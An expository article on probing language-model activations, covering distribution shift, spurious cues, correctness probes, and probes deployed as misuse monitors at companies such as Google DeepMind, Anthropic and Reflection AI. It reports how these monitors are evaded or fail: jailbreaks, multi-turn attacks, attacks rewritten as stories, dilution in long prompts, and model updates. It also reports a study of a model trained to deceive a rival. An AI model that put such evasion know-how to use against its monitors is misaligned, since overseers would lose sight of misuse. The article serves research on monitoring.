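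Gekhman and colleagues trained a classifier on language models' activations, and it helped to choose better answers than the models gave by default, whether or not the models used the directions it read. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can also show that training made a variable easier to extract, even if the network's later layers don't use it.

This defence doesn't support explanations of behaviour. Suppose a model writes "are" after a plural noun, and a probe shows that the model's activations contained the noun's number. To say that the model wrote "are" because of this information, we still have to change the information and see whether the verb changes.

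## Does a probe that works on one dataset work on another?

A probe that works on one dataset can fail on another, even when the network hasn't changed. Usable information is an average over one joint distribution of activations and labels. If the mix of inputs changes, the best decoder in the family may change, and so may its score.

Experimenters also have to learn the decoder from a finite sample. A small sample is sometimes enough. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that a probe of answer correctness in GPT-2 reached 89% of its full-data accuracy with 25 labelled examples. But a sample gives little evidence about kinds of input that it doesn't contain.

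Suppose we train a probe on one dataset and score it on a second. For a family that can predict the base rate, such as logistic regression,

H(Y) − cross-entropy of the old probe = I_V(A→Y) − gap

All the terms refer to the second dataset. The gap is the old probe's cross-entropy minus that of the best decoder in the family, so it is never negative. A good score therefore proves that the new dataset contains at least that much usable information. A bad score can mean that there is little usable information or that the gap is large, and we have to refit the probe on the new data to find out which.

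### Three possible results

The toy activation (a, b) can produce all three results. Suppose we train a linear probe to tell whether a equals b, using only examples in which b is +1. The probe learns to output "yes" when a is +1, which is always right on these examples. We then try it on new data.

| New data | Old probe's accuracy | Linear usable information |
|---|---|---|
| b is always +1, and a is +1 nine times in ten | 100% | 0.47 bits |
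| b is always −1 | 0% | 1 bit |
| b varies at random | 50% | 0 bits |

If the old probe succeeds, as in the first row, the same weights can extract the variable from the new data. The usable information in that row is below 1 bit only because the label is easier to guess in advance. Success on new data makes it less likely that the probe relies on a quirk of the first dataset, although both datasets could share the quirk.

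In the second row, the old probe fails, but a refitted one would be perfect. Each dataset needs a different decoder to extract the variable, so we need to know which dataset an example came from before we can read the variable. Training one probe on both datasets would show whether a single decoder can work on both. In the toy example it can't, because mixing the two datasets gives the third row.

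In the third row, the information is present but no linear probe can extract it. This is hard to establish with real activations, because a refitted probe might succeed with more training data.

### Probes that learn a correlated cue

Real probes also learn cues that happen to match the label in the training data. The forum post *Probing Is Not Enough* describes a probe meant to detect whether a model is aware of being monitored. Its AUROC was 1.00, but removing a single tag from the prompts lowered it to 0.50. Removing a random stretch of text of the same length made little difference, so the probe had evidently learned to detect the tag. The fall to 0.50 doesn't show that the activations lack information about awareness, because a probe refitted on prompts without the tag might still succeed.

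A single word can also mislead a probe. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* labelled a sentence about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency".

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) did include the refitting step. It studied a Gemma model that had learned, through rewards, to answer an ally truthfully and deceive a rival. When the model is truthful, the truth and its answer coincide, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't tell them apart. Such a probe could score near zero when the model was deceiving, as one would expect if it had learned to read the answer. A linear probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the truth perfectly. Unlike in the toy example, one linear decoder worked for the whole mixture, and the first probe had failed because of its training data.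 (Adding the better probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model used that direction.)

### Probes for correct answers

Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a model need not represent how the answer relates to the world. A probe can still predict correctness by detecting how hard the question is. In that study, answer accuracy ranged from 62.2% in one category of questions to 19.5% in another. A probe on the hidden state beat the strongest prompt-based baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, which was within the noise. On obscure questions alone, it did 2.5 points worse than the baseline.

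*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found an even stronger cue in a task where the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base. The identifier alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.9826 for a Qwen model. Adding hidden states to the best predictor built from the model's output raised the AUROC by 0.0016. On multiple-choice questions, where the output baseline left more room for improvement, the gain was 0.0289.

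In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used random forests to predict whether six models' answers were correct, and reported an accuracy of about 75%. On trivia questions, the classifier that read Gemma 2 9B's hidden states was 78.5% accurate, but always predicting "correct" would have scored 73.5%. The gap was wider for Qwen 2.5 3B, at 74.9% against 56.5%. They trained and tested each classifier on questions from the same collection, so these figures don't show whether a classifier would work on a different collection.

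Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, tested whether classifiers trained to detect errors on one dataset work on others. The classifiers detected errors well from the activations at the answer's tokens, but generalised only between tasks that require similar skills. The researchers concluded that these results are evidence against a universal truthfulness feature.

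Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried to explain such failures geometrically in *Correctness Is a Direction*. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then scored new answers by how far their activations lay along it. They fitted directions on ARC (science questions), MMLU (exams in many subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). The table shows how the ARC direction did on other tests, in percentage points above or below the score from choosing the answer the model rates most probable.

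| Test | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The ARC direction mostly transferred to other factual questions. On TruthfulQA, it helped much less than a direction refitted to that dataset. On HellaSwag, even a refitted direction did worse than the models' own outputs for Gemma and Llama, but 50 examples are too few to conclude that no linear probe would succeed. The ARC direction also failed to help when the model wrote its own answers to trivia questions. Using it to choose among five generated answers gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for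 picking a correct answer whenever one of the five was correct.

Armstrong and colleagues attributed the pattern to the angles between the directions. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.17 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), so they concluded that models keep separate subspaces for different kinds of correctness. But in Qwen 1.5B, the ARC direction transferred very well to MMLU biology even though the ARC and biology directions were nearly perpendicular. The direction fitted on biology gave no improvement, probably because it came from only 10 to 30 examples.

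Sampling noise alone can make directions look perpendicular. In Llama 1B, the average difference was 8.1 times as long as the typical standard deviation of one coordinate. With 2,048 coordinates and 50 examples, pure noise would have a length of √(2048/50), or 6.4, on the same scale. If the coordinates are about equally noisy, two independent estimates of exactly the same direction would then have a cosine of only

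(8.1² − 6.4²) / 8.1² ≈ 0.38

The observed cosines were lower than this, so noise may not explain everything, but they should be compared with 0.38 instead of 1.

The gains over the model's own output are uncertain too, because the baseline may have been weak. It scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens given the question, and the model might have done better if the prompt had included all the options together.

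Simple test statements can also make correctness look easier to extract than it is. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built more realistic datasets. They drew plausible true and false sentences from tables, and used collections of questions to build true-or-false sets tailored to each model. Earlier findings held up only partly in two open models, and generalising to text the models had generated remained difficult.

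Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They divide false answers into those based on an association the model learned in training and those with no such basis. Standard detection methods failed on the first kind, whose activations largely overlapped with those for correct answers. Activations for the second kind formed distinct clusters that were easy to detect. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or false.

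Recall would then be a cue that correlates with correctness. Suppose a probe detects recall perfectly and treats every recalled answer as correct. It would catch 90% of the errors in a dataset where nine in ten errors are baseless guesses, but only 10% where nine in ten come from learned associations. Popular misconceptions probably come from learned associations, which would help explain why a direction fitted on science questions does less well on TruthfulQA.

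### Probes as monitors of deployed models

A company that uses a probe to monitor its model for misuse needs only accurate predictions, but they have to stay accurate on whatever users send, including attempts to evade the probe. If the probe relies on a cue that the harmful answer doesn't depend on, an attacker can easily remove that cue.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold on short prompts, then tested it on prompts of up to a million tokens, most of which were computer code.

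| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |

The first probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only 1/9,000 of the result. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it also failed until Kramár and colleagues trained it on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much. The same kind of probe could therefore have extracted the information all along. The rolling probe, which scores windows of ten tokens and reports the highest score, worked on long prompts after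 training only on short ones.

Taking the highest score can cause the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to trigger a false alarm. One such probe flagged 1.12% of short ordinary prompts and 82.14% of long ones.

Other new inputs remained difficult. The rolling probe missed 2.41% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used to classify the text, missed 20.65% of the rewritten attacks, so they were hard to recognise from the text too.

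If one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of the short prompts that the rolling probe flags would be real attacks, despite its low false-alarm rate. Companies therefore often use a probe as a low-compute first screen and send suspicious cases to a larger classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for guarding against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange, and a second stage combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. The 0.05% includes correct flags and covers both stages, so it isn't the probe's own false-positive rate. In over 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers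 to all eight test questions.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI tested a probe alone in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). They trained the probe, a small recurrent network, on over a million labelled passages from sessions in which a model used tools. They set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On the test set, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions, but these rates varied widely by source.

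| Source of sessions | Harmful sessions detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks and harmless tasks | 97.8% | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.93% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 98.1% | 9.64% |
| Gray Swan, a security company | 89.8% | 19.30% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | not tested | 0.56% |

The training data included examples from all of the first four sources, so false-alarm rates can differ greatly even without a new kind of input. The Gray Swan figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 8.57 percentage points. On isolated requests from a separate benchmark, the probe detected 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.73% of harmless ones. Language models labeled the sessions, so the session results measure agreement with those labels.

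Updating the monitored model can also disrupt a probe, because the same text then produces different activations. Suppose harmless inputs have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an update raises every score by 0.5, the ranking of inputs and the AUROC stay the same, but the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4%.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found this pattern with released updates. False-alarm rates moved while AUROC changed little, so checking AUROC missed most of the damaging updates. Estimating the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts detected most of these updates. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts returned the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without retraining the probe.
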